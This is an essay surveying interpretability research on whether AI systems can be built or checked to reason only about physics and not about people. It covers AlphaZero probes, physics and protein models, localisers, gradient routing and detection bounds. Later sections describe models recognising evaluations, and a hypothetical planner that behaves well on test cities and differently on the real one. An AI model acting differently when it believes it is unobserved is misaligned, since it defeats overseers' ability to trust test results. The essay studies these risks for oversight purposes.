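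The network represents what an opponent could do. Probes could detect whether the other side was threatening checkmate on the next move, with greater accuracy in later layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network considers its opponent's possible moves and their consequences, at least one move ahead. It is hard to say whether this counts as treating the opponent as an agent. The umbrella test can't settle the question, because both players can see the whole board and neither has a false belief to track. The existence of a mating move is also a fact about the position, much as a bridge's breaking load is a fact about the bridge. If Shah is right that a strict ban should cover agents in general, overseers would have to settle cases like this before they could address reasoning about humans.

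### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts they had already defined, and they warned that their probes showed correlation, not that the model used the concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract concepts that human players lack.

They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with inferior lines that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in activation space, with most of its entries at zero, that satisfied

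v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t,

where z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of a rejected one. The idea is that AlphaZero chose the line because it contains more of something, and v points towards that something. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

Schut and colleagues discarded most of the resulting directions after two tests. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions typical of a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because these were no easier to rebuild from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from activations on human games. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

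Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the survivors. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Converted from percentages, their scores were:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but they solved only eleven more puzzles in total, which is weak evidence. The later puzzles may have been easier, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions. The student networks provide better evidence because that experiment included a comparison, and the networks improved much more after training on positions for a given concept than on random ones.

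One of the concepts involved provoking a weakness. AlphaZero moved a bishop forward only to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had originally wanted for it. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice work in one variation. Before studying the concept, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on it, and afterwards in two of four.

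Schut and colleagues also checked that directions of this kind affect play. They tested strategic themes that humans already have names for. When they pushed AlphaZero's activations towards a theme's direction, it solved more of the puzzles on that theme. But they conveyed the new concepts only through examples, without defining them. An overseer could therefore show that a direction affects a network's behaviour without being able to say what it represents, and this problem would be worse outside chess.

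### Orbits without Newton

A chess network might be unusually readable because people have analysed chess for centuries. Physics offers a different test because researchers know exactly which law generated the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions (R² above 0.9999).

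Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network which had organised its predictions around masses, positions and velocities should need only a few examples to learn to output this force. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to work out what law its answers followed. Five different samples gave five different laws, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

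They chose to test how the network learns instead of reading its activations. They argued that if several descriptions of the planets can be read from the activations, a probe cannot show which one the network uses.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model and traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Each coordinate was cut into 7,000 bins and each bin was treated as a separate token, so at the start of training nothing in the network represented bin 3,500 as being next to bin 3,501. A linear probe on the trained model recovered only a rough map of space (R² = 0.86), and a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance without reliable distances.

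Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the inputs to make the predictions more stable. Newton's law still did not appear by default. It depended on how many past positions the network could see. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜ Δt²,

where aₜ is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only two positions has to work out the last term, which amounts to calculating the force. A network that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse to them, as Kepler did, and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues trained probes for both kinds of quantity:

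| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The probes distinguish two ways of solving the same physics problem, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to distinguish reasoning about humans from reasoning about physics. But this worked only because Liu and colleagues knew both candidates in advance and had both networks to compare. A researcher with only the ellipse-fitting network might have seen 0.9 for force and concluded that the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. Liu and colleagues also didn't edit the activations to check that the networks used either quantity.

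These experiments also show that a network's training data is an unreliable guide to what the network contains. Every orbit in the data obeyed Newton's law, yet a network could predict the orbits very accurately without using that law.

### Vortices and proteins

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, did edit the activations of a physics model. Their model, Walrus, learned from a large collection of simulations, ranging from mixing fluids to supernovae, and predicts how a simulation will continue. The researchers ran it on flows with vortices and on smooth flows, averaged the activations for each, and took the difference:

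Δ = (average with vortices) − (average without).

Subtracting Δ from Walrus's activations during a swirling flow removed the vortices. Walrus predicts the change from each moment to the next, so an edit that only suppressed change would also leave the flow smooth. To test for this, the researchers added Δ during a smooth flow, and vortices formed. Other directions found in the same way made fluids mix more diffusely or made a vortex form sooner.

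The vortex direction also worked in simulations that were not used to calculate it. In a simulation of two gases, it increased rotation, especially along shock fronts, where real vortices would be likely. In a simulation of reacting chemicals, which has no fluid flow, it turned drifting spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of rotation, which is a large conclusion to draw from mostly visual evidence. They could not establish whether the altered simulations were physically realistic, and strong edits badly distorted the pressure and velocity.

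A language model might have readable concepts only because it absorbed them from human writing. Walrus learned from numerical data without any text, and Fear and colleagues point out that such data gives less reason to expect readable concepts. AlphaZero and Walrus are evidence that interpretability tools don't depend on a model having learned from human text.

Protein models allow a broader survey, because biologists have already labelled so many proteins. ESM-2 sees only sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learns to fill in hidden ones. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on all six layers of its smallest version, which turned 320 activations per amino acid into about 10,000 features. They compared these features with the labels in Swiss-Prot, a protein database, and counted a match when

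F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

was above 0.5. Precision is the share of a feature's activity that falls inside the labelled regions, and recall is the share of the labelled material it picks up.

Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a label, together covering up to 143 biological concepts. At most 46 of the original units in a layer matched a label, covering 15 concepts. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, no features matched a biological concept, although hundreds still responded to particular amino acids.

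The scoring rule made a large difference. One feature responded only to two amino acids in each example of a certain enzyme region. Its precision was therefore 1, but its recall was only 0.011 because the region is hundreds of amino acids long, which gives an F1 of 0.02. Simon and Zou counted whole regions instead, which raised both the recall and the F1 to 1. Their choice is sensible because the feature detects the enzyme very well, but an auditor scoring by individual amino acid would have rejected it.

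Larger protein models seem to be easier to interpret. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports features that match 233 of 476 concepts in the three-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, compared with 72 or 95 in the smallest version, depending on the type of autoencoder. The method has since been applied to a six-billion-parameter model, whose features for 6.8 billion proteins are publicly available, according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026).

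However, Swiss-Prot concepts account for fewer than 20 per cent of the features that Simon and Zou found. They had a language model describe some of the others, a few of which may correspond to biology that nobody has catalogued. An overseer who wanted to certify from the features alone that ESM-2 contains nothing about people would have to explain all the features that match no Swiss-Prot concept. In practice nobody worries about this, because ESM-2's training data is known.

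### What the training data can and can't settle

None of these researchers searched for people and failed to find them. They took the absence of a human model for granted because of what went into the training. For AlphaZero, that inference is strong enough to put in mathematical form. Let S be everything that people chose, including the rules of chess, the layout of the network and the training settings, and let W be the finished weights. If people influence W only through S, then

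I(people; W) ≤ I(people; S) ≤ U(S),

because computation cannot add mutual information. If S fits into 10,000 bytes, the weights contain at most 80,000 bits of information about people, equivalent to about 1,700 words of plain text. The true figure must be far lower, since nearly all of S is about chess and computing. This bound does not cover facts about people that a system could deduce from physics and biology, but a chess program has neither to work from.

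Kumar and Garrabrant observed that every task, even one that seems independent of people, carries a little information about the motives behind it. They cite work by Shah and others on inferring people's preferences from the state of their surroundings. An unbroken vase in a busy corridor, for instance, suggests that the people who walk past it are taking care. A system that learned engineering from drawings of footbridges would find railings about a metre high on nearly all of them. It could infer roughly how tall the users are and that they want to avoid falling.

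More information about people leaks into the training data as tasks become more realistic. A gigabyte of bridge drawings raises the bound on that information to eight billion bits, which is too high to be reassuring even though most of those bits describe steel. Protein databases also carry information about people, because they contain more data from the organisms that biologists like to study. For a model trained on the internet, the argument from training data gives no assurance unless developers can first remove the information about people.

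An overseer of such a model would have to examine the network itself to establish that it contains no model of humans. AlphaZero and Walrus would be useful for calibrating any tool meant to do this. If the tool seemed to find a model of humans in either, its developers would know that it was detecting something else.

### Would a physics-only system be any use?

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, published in May 2020 by MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger, includes a proposal called "STEM AI". Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. The drawback is that many of the jobs people want AI to do require some understanding of people.

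The following year, Garrabrant hoped that developers could build a very capable physics system without a model of humans, that it would be safer, and that it would be enough to save the world. He thought the chance of all three being true was still high enough to deserve a lot of attention.

Shah agreed that such systems were possible for some tasks, such as predicting the structure of proteins, which DeepMind's AlphaFold does. But he would probably have bet against training one to reason well about science in general, because it would have to discover how to reason by a process like evolution, and learning from humans is much easier. Hobson added that the existing methods work on problems that a computer could in principle solve by brute force, such as Go. Garrabrant hoped to turn practical projects, such as building a quantum computer, into mathematical questions of this kind, but admitted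 that he did not know how to get from there to goals such as reliable brain scanning.

Steve Byrnes, another safety researcher in the audience, thought an AI that cannot interact with people seemed uncompetitive and unable either to take over the world or to solve the alignment problem. He found brain scanning a helpful example but wasn't fully convinced, and he asked for another. Garrabrant could not offer one from real physics. He instead described an imaginary universe where solving one mathematical puzzle unlocks unlimited computing power, to show that the answer depends on facts about the world and not on the nature of intelligence. That is true, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's question about this universe. Joe Collman, also in the audience, pointed out that even with a decisive technology, someone would still have to make the world safe afterwards. Kumar and Garrabrant had raised much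 the same problem in 2019, when they asked how anyone would get from a superb theorem prover to a better future.

As of the end of 2026, Shah's bet looks good. The leading systems in mathematics are general models trained on human text. In July 2025, such models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. General models have also begun to design proteins. Specialised biology models, which contain no model of humans, are still useful as tools, but the general models that use them were trained on an enormous amount of text about people.

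These successes also weaken the case for physics-only systems in some fields. When the judges are people, knowing about them can help a designer win approval for bad work. But a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and knowing about mathematicians wouldn't help a designer get a false step past it. A person still has to confirm that the computer checked the intended theorem. Similarly, a laboratory test can show whether a protein binds to its target.

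No such check exists for a transit system or most other large engineering projects, where a panel has to approve the plans long before anyone can see how they work out. A planner that knows nothing about its panel would be most valuable for these projects. But developers now have strong commercial reasons to use a general model, which has inevitably learned a lot about how panels think from its training data.

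## Are the two kinds of reasoning separate inside one model?

A general model that can design a bridge has also learned a great deal about the people who will inspect it. An overseer would worry less about this if the model stored the two kinds of knowledge in separate units, some for loads and stresses and others for what people believe and how they react. She could then monitor the second group while the model worked on the bridge, and stop the work if those units became active.

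Human brains are partly organised this way. Brain imaging has found regions that respond mainly to language, others that respond when we think about somebody's state of mind, and others that become more active as a problem gets harder, whether it is arithmetic or logic. Several research groups have looked for counterparts to these regions in language models.

### Borrowing the brain-imaging tests

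Neuroscientists find the language regions in a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences and when they read strings of made-up words. They call this kind of test a localiser. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) ran this one on 18 language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked out the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to the sentences compared with the made-up words.

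The researchers then switched those units off in ten of the models. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, it produced "foxfool" and then "fool" several times. When they switched off the same number of random units, it finished the sentence correctly. The other models also lost much of their language ability, and switching off one unit in 800 was enough to lower scores sharply.

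The localiser for thinking about people compares ten stories about a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. The one for general reasoning compares hard sums with easy ones. Only four of ten models showed the expected damage on false-belief questions when the researchers switched off the units identified using the belief stories. On mathematics, only three of ten did. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, so larger ones might have been more specialised.

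Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the experiment on 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. They used more tests and added a stricter comparison, with the units that had responded least. Switching off the supposed theory-of-mind units did not lower theory-of-mind scores significantly more than switching off random units or the least responsive ones. Switching off the units picked out by the arithmetic localiser lowered those scores more than switching off the supposed theory-of-mind units did.

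The localiser is probably more at fault than the models. A unit can respond strongly to a story without affecting the answer, just as a probe can read information that a network never uses. The photograph stories may also be a poor comparison. Sahin and colleagues found that Qwen uses many of the same attention heads for outdated beliefs and outdated photographs. Subtracting the responses to one from the responses to the other would cancel this shared processing and leave incidental differences among twenty short stories.

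### Social and physical problems side by side

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of by how active they were. They studied six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

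Each task consists of pairs of very similar problems with different answers. In one physical task, a torch shines on charcoal or on a knife blade, and the model has to say whether the surface absorbs or reflects the light. In one social task, Ali wins or loses a competition, and the model has to say how Ali feels. Han and colleagues gave every neuron a score,

score = (z₁ − z₂) × g,

where z₁ and z₂ are its activations on the two versions, and g is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer rises with the neuron's activation. A neuron whose activation is 2.0 on one version and 0.5 on the other, with g = 0.2, scores 0.3. To score highly, a neuron must both respond to the change in the problem and influence the answer.

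For each task, the researchers listed the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks of the same kind and 3.0 per cent for two tasks of different kinds.

They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers. While a model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of the neurons listed for another task with those neurons' activations from the opposite version of the current problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The table gives the average results for each kind of task.

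| Kind of task | Overlap with the same kind | Overlap with other kinds | Accuracy lost when overwriting neurons from the same kind | Accuracy lost when overwriting neurons from other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 3.7 points |

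This is good evidence that large models partly separate these kinds of reasoning without being designed to. Unfortunately for an overseer, the separation is weakest for social reasoning. The difference between 7.9 and 3.7 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.146), but with only nine social tasks, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The small loss suggests that social reasoning is spread over many neurons, or that the nine tasks have less in common than nine kinds of arithmetic problem.

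An overlap of 3 per cent is much larger than chance would produce, because the lists are very short compared with the network. In Mistral-Small, each list contains about 1,300 of the model's 1.3 million neurons, so two random lists would share only one or two. On the simplest reading of the published overlaps, I calculate that two tasks of different kinds share about 80 neurons in that model, and two of the same kind about 260. Some sharing is unavoidable, because every task ends with the choice of an answer.

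The separation also fades as the lists get longer. When Han and colleagues took the top 5 per cent of neurons, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within a kind and 10.2 per cent between kinds. Longer lists naturally overlap more, but two random lists of that length would overlap by only about 2.6 per cent. The models seem to have a few specialised neurons and much shared machinery.

The wording of the tasks might explain part of the pattern. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, and social problems naturally mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks by how similar their text was. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match to the four kinds, the best text-based grouping scored 0.39 and the grouping based on neurons scored 0.78. GPT-2, which fails nearly all the reasoning problems, separated only language from the rest. Wording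 explains some of the result, but probably not most of it.

The result is harder to apply to a bridge. The social problems are easy, and none requires the model to track someone's false belief. Each task is also either physical or social, whereas an engineering project involves both. The score only detects what differs between two versions of a problem. If both versions of a bridge problem have the same inspector, a neuron that represents him will have the same activation in both, so z₁ − z₂ is zero and the neuron's score is zero. A list of the neurons that solve a physical problem can therefore leave out a representation of a person that influenced both answers.

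### Where the boundary falls

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for natural groupings without deciding on the kinds beforehand. They took about 16,000 features that a sparse autoencoder had found halfway through Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, and ran 50,000 documents through the model. For every pair of features, they counted how often both were active in the same block of 256 tokens. Their most successful measure of association was the phi coefficient,

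φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁.m₀.m.₁m.₀),

where m₁₁ counts the blocks with both features active, m₀₀ those with neither, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ those with only one. The terms under the root count the blocks where each feature is active or inactive, whatever the other does. Suppose two features are each active in 20 blocks out of 100, and 15 of those are the same blocks. Then φ = (15 × 75 − 5 × 5) / 1,600, or about 0.69. If the features were unrelated, φ would be near zero.

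Li and colleagues used these numbers to sort the features into groups, and then asked whether features in the same group also point in similar directions in activation space. They do, far more than chance would allow. A simple classifier could predict a feature's group from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above what it achieved on random directions. (That shows the grouping is real. It doesn't show that the groups are cleanly separated.)

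With two groups, one covered mathematics and code and the other covered English prose. With three, the prose group split into short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary debates, and long scientific papers. The two-group division therefore puts a paper about bridges with chat rooms rather than with equations. The groups seem to follow a document's style at least as much as its subject. A model explaining its bridge design in prose would activate many features from the same group as a model writing about people, so an overseer who used these groups to detect reasoning about people would get many false alarms.

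### Technical tasks with people in them

Even if the two kinds of reasoning happened in completely separate regions of a model, the model could still use both for a technical task, because it may notice that someone set the task and reason about that person.

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the audit found cases of unstated evaluation awareness, in which the model believed it was being tested or graded but didn't say so.

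A model could infer from purely technical material that somebody is testing it. For example, a coding exercise may have unusually tidy files and a single planted fault, while a real project has years of clutter. The model might then reason about what the tester hoped to find, or it might simply have learned that tidy exercises call for a certain kind of answer. Both would break a rule against using information about people, but only the first treats the tester as an agent.

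A description that mentions a test is only a reason to investigate, because the tool can invent details. The best check would be to compare descriptions from tests with descriptions from ordinary work of the same kind. If testing were mentioned in 20 per cent of the tests and 18 per cent of the ordinary jobs, the mentions would mostly reflect a habit of the tool. If the second figure were 1 per cent, they would reflect something about the tests. Researchers could then weaken the corresponding direction in the model's activations to see whether its belief that it was being tested affected its behaviour.

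The transit planner shows why this might matter. In Kumar and Garrabrant's example, developers run the system on invented cities before giving it the real one. A system that recognised an invented city as a test could submit sound designs for all the invented cities and something else for the real one. It would only need to know that someone was checking, which doesn't require a detailed understanding of psychology.

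Monitoring a model's "people" units is also harder if the model often reasons about who set a problem, because those units will then be active during much of its honest technical work. People would soon switch off an alarm that stopped the work every time this happened.

### Filtering the training data

Models do not cleanly separate the two kinds of reasoning by themselves, but developers could try to make them do so. The simplest way is to remove unwanted material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

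Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They searched the training text for suspicious terms, used a classifier to decide which of the matching documents to remove, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. On the questions about the removed subject that were hardest to answer by shortcuts, the models did about as well as guessing, and they showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

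However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it. This would be a serious weakness in a physics-only system, because a model that had never read about examiners could still learn from the ramp question that the examiner has forty scripts left and a train to catch.

Text about people would also be much harder to filter out than text about biological weapons, which makes up a tiny share of ordinary text. Suppose half of a ten-trillion-token collection contains useful information about people, and a filter catches 99 per cent of that half. It would still miss 50 billion tokens, or about 400,000 novels' worth of text. Much of this would be inside technical documents, as safety margins for careless users, customer complaints, or textbook warnings about common student mistakes.

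A stricter filter would soon remove material the model needs. For example, someone who asks for a quieter pump also wants it to work, and a model has to know something about people to infer this. *Deep Ignorance* could filter out its subject without harming the model's other abilities because most tasks don't depend on that subject.

### Giving a subject its own part of the network

Developers can try to confine what a model learns about a subject to one part of the network, instead of removing that subject from the training data. Alex Cloud, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024).

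In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing restricts which weights an example may adjust, according to a label on the example. In its simplest form, the update is

new weights = old weights − η · m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x),

where ∇L(x) lists how the error on example x changes with each weight, η sets the size of the step, and m(x) is a list of ones and zeros that the developers choose. The symbol ⊙ means that each number in one list multiplies its counterpart in the other. For a text about viruses, m(x) could be 1 for the weights in a reserved part of the network and 0 everywhere else. The whole network still processes the text, but only the reserved part learns from it.

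After training, the developers can delete the reserved part. An overseer might prefer to keep and monitor it, since she would know where to look without needing a probe to find it. If the reserved part held everything the model knew about people, she would have the readable boundary that Garrabrant's rule needs.

The method doesn't require a label on every relevant example. Cloud and colleagues routed a short list of words connected with viruses to a reserved part of a language model. Deleting that part also harmed the model's predictions of other words in texts about viruses. They call this absorption, in a different sense from the one used for sparse autoencoders. Once the reserved part has begun to handle a subject, it is already active when the model trains on an unlabelled text about that subject, so it tends to learn the new material too. The models did somewhat worse on other text,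 and the results depended on careful choice of settings.

Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues developed an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) to handle wrong labels. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, confining the Spanish to the reserved part, and a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, confining the biology in the same way. When some of the labels were wrong, deleting the reserved part gave a better trade-off between losing the chosen subject and keeping everything else than filtering the data did. Restoring the biology took seven times as many steps of further training as it did after a standard method for making a finished model forget. The method also slowed the learning of everything else, which was equivalent to wasting about 5 per cent of the computation.

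These results are encouraging, but they come from small models and subjects that are fairly easy to label. Nearly every sentence is either Spanish or not, and although biology is harder to label, an encyclopedia has separate articles about it. Knowledge of people is more mixed in with other knowledge. The sentence "the engineer added a second bolt because inspectors expect one" contains both a fact about the bridge and a fact about the people who inspect it. If the developers label the sentence as being about people, the reserved part of the network also learns about bolts, and if they don't, the rest of the network learns about inspectors.

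Han and colleagues found that ordinary training keeps language tasks fairly separate from other tasks, but social tasks much less so. This suggests that routing would also have to work against the model's tendency to reuse components across tasks. If the same attention heads track an outdated belief and an outdated variable in a program, developers would have to either duplicate them or put part of the model's programming ability into the reserved region. Duplicating the heads would reduce the model's capability, and putting programming ability in the reserved region would bring back the false alarms over debugging.

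### Training a network to hide an attribute

Garrabrant's comparison with a credit-scoring network, trained until its last layer no longer reveals applicants' race, points to another method.

The usual technique, known as adversarial training, sets two networks against each other. (Shah used the same term for a different technique.) The first network predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. The second, the adversary, reads the first one's last layer and tries to predict race. The adversary adjusts its weights to reduce its own error, L_race, while the first network adjusts its weights to reduce

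L = L_credit − λ L_race.

The minus sign rewards the first network for making the adversary fail, and λ sets how much that matters compared with predicting loans well. If λ is too low, race stays easy to read. If it is too high, the network discards information it needs to judge a loan, such as a postcode that correlates with both race and income. When the adversary does no better than guessing, the developers might conclude that the information about race is gone.

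Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg tested that conclusion in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained networks on tweets for tasks such as predicting sentiment, while an adversary tried to detect the writer's race, gender or age from the network's activations. By the end of training, the adversary performed at about chance. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier on the same activations, and it detected the attributes well above chance across several tasks. A stronger adversary made the attributes harder to detect but did not reliably remove them, and Elazar and Goldberg advised against relying on the method to remove sensitive information.

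This happens because the network is trained against only one adversary, which is still learning. The network can move the information around faster than the adversary can find it, or store it in a form that this adversary decodes poorly. A new classifier can train for as long as it needs on a network that no longer changes. The original training therefore reduces the information usable by that one adversary, but not necessarily by other classifiers.

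A tool for detecting information about people in a model would have the same problem on a larger scale. Race in those experiments was a single label with two values, which the researchers could check. "Anything about people" covers many attributes, and an adversary trained to detect a reviewer's profession could miss information about his impatience. A credit-scoring network makes its decision from its last layer, so that is a sensible place to check, but a model reasoning through a long bridge design uses information at thousands of points.

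Developers who train a model against their best detector also can't use that detector as an independent check anymore. If the detector finds nothing after training, either the model has stopped representing people or it represents them in a way the detector misses. The developers would need a different detector, kept out of training, to tell which.

### What human feedback puts back

Even if developers managed to train a physics system that contained no information about humans, they would probably still want humans to check its reasoning. Garrabrant and Shah agreed that this checking would give the system new information about humans.

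Feedback on results need not have this effect. If a model predicts that a beam will sag by 4 millimetres and a test measures 9, the verdict depends on the beam. Anyone who already knows the physics learns nothing about the engineer who reads the gauge. In symbols, if V is the verdict, then

I(people; V | physics) = 0.

Feedback on the process, by contrast, carries information about reviewers. Suppose a reviewer has to say which of two correct derivations of the sag shows better reasoning. Correctness can't be the basis for the choice, so it reflects what the reviewer finds clear, familiar or convincing. Each verdict can carry up to 1 bit of information about reviewers, so 100,000 verdicts can carry up to 100,000 bits, more than the 80,000-bit ceiling for AlphaZero. The real amount would be much lower because repeated verdicts would largely duplicate one another, but all of it would concern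 what reviewers approve of.

Garrabrant imagined that people have a knack for solving differential equations that they can't write down as a program and that has nothing to do with being human. A system trained on their solutions could in principle learn only that knack. But he thought that the oversight in IDA would bring in "the richness of being human" even when the task did not. Shah said there seems to be no correct, human-independent way to give feedback on a process.

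Developers could avoid the leak by having people record only results, or by replacing those people with an automatic score. Shah raised both options, but he and Garrabrant agreed that IDA's supporters would have little interest in a version without feedback on the process, because IDA's safety is supposed to come from that feedback.

Garrabrant still hoped that careful instructions could keep the leak small. He thought that in the best version of IDA, the human experts would contribute only a general method for breaking problems into parts, and kindly aliens could do the job almost as well. Hobson objected that information would leak through side channels even if the humans were only solving equations. Garrabrant agreed in theory, but thought a system might become very useful before the leak caused trouble.

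That hope is more reasonable for equations than for a transit system. The aliens might not care whether a plan opens with a summary or how much risk is acceptable on a station platform, but human reviewers would, and the system would learn their preferences. Developers who had filtered people out of the training data would then be teaching the system about the reviewers who decide whether to trust it.

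## Can a test show that reasoning about people is absent?

Suppose developers remove information about people from the training data of an AI system that designs bridges, give it feedback only on measured results, and then run every detector they have on it. If the detectors find nothing, that doesn't prove the system reasons only about physics. To prove that, the developers would have to show that the system uses no fact about people, in any form the network could store it, on any input the system might receive. A single confirmed counterexample would disprove the claim, such as finding that editing the system's representation of a reviewer's impatience changes the design.

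A search that finds no reasoning about people could have missed it in several ways. The researchers may not have tested for the right concept. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering concepts that nobody thought of, but the feature dictionary may lack an entry for the one that matters. The detector may also be too weak to read the information in the form the network stores it, as the logistic probe was for the pedestrian's scrambled intention. Or the network may contain a readable model of reviewers that none of the test problems activates.

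### What ten thousand clean inputs establish

Suppose the system reasons about people on a fraction p of inputs, and the detector catches a share s of those cases. Leaving false alarms aside, each randomly chosen input raises an alarm with probability sp. The chance of no alarms on n inputs is

P(no alarms) = (1 − sp)ⁿ.

The chance of a clean run falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds roughly 3 / (sn), so after a clean run the developers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that p is below that figure. For 10,000 inputs, the bound is about 0.03 per cent if the detector misses nothing and about 0.05 per cent if it catches 60 per cent of cases. A system that handles a million requests could still reason about people on up to 300 of them, or 500 with the weaker detector. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developers would need three million clean inputs, or five million with the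 weaker detector.

The developers also have to find out s, the share of cases the detector catches. They could train copies of the system to take account of a reviewer and count how many of these planted cases it catches. Suppose it catches every case that involves the reviewer's patience and none that involves his expertise, and 60 per cent of the planted cases involve patience. The average is then 60 per cent, but for a system that models only expertise the true figure is zero, and a run with no detections puts no limit on how often the system reasons about the reviewer. Testing more inputs would not help, because the detector would miss this kind of case every time.

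A run with no alarms is also hard to get. A detector that gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of inputs will produce about 100 alarms in 10,000 inputs even if the system never reasons about people. The developers can raise the threshold until the alarms stop, but the detector will then miss more real cases, which lowers s and loosens the bound.

Both bounds hold only for inputs like those tested. If the transit planner reasons about its panel only when the data look real, testing it on ten million invented cities will produce no alarms. The developers could test it on real cities, but the first such test would itself create the situation they were worried about.

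### What the feature dictionary leaves out

A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly, and an overseer who looks only at the features will not see what is in the remainder, which is the activation minus its reconstruction. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The linear map that best predicted the remainder from the activation accounted for about half of it, though the figure varied from 15 to 72 per cent between autoencoders. This suggests that the autoencoders consistently fail to learn some large groups of directions.

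They then measured how much of the activation neither the features nor the linear map could explain:

unexplained share = 1 − R²(a, â + Ba).

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, this share stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, with the number of active features held fixed. Larger dictionaries reduced only the linear part of the remainder. They also did poorly on mostly the same passages as the smaller ones, so an overseer who switched to a larger dictionary would still miss many of the same things.

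The model uses what the dictionary leaves out. When Engels and colleagues tested the linear and nonlinear parts of the remainder separately, each affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Nobody knows what the nonlinear part contains. An autoencoder trained on it did worse than one trained on the linear part and found features that were harder to interpret, which suggests that the nonlinear part holds fewer features of the usual kind that a larger dictionary could capture.

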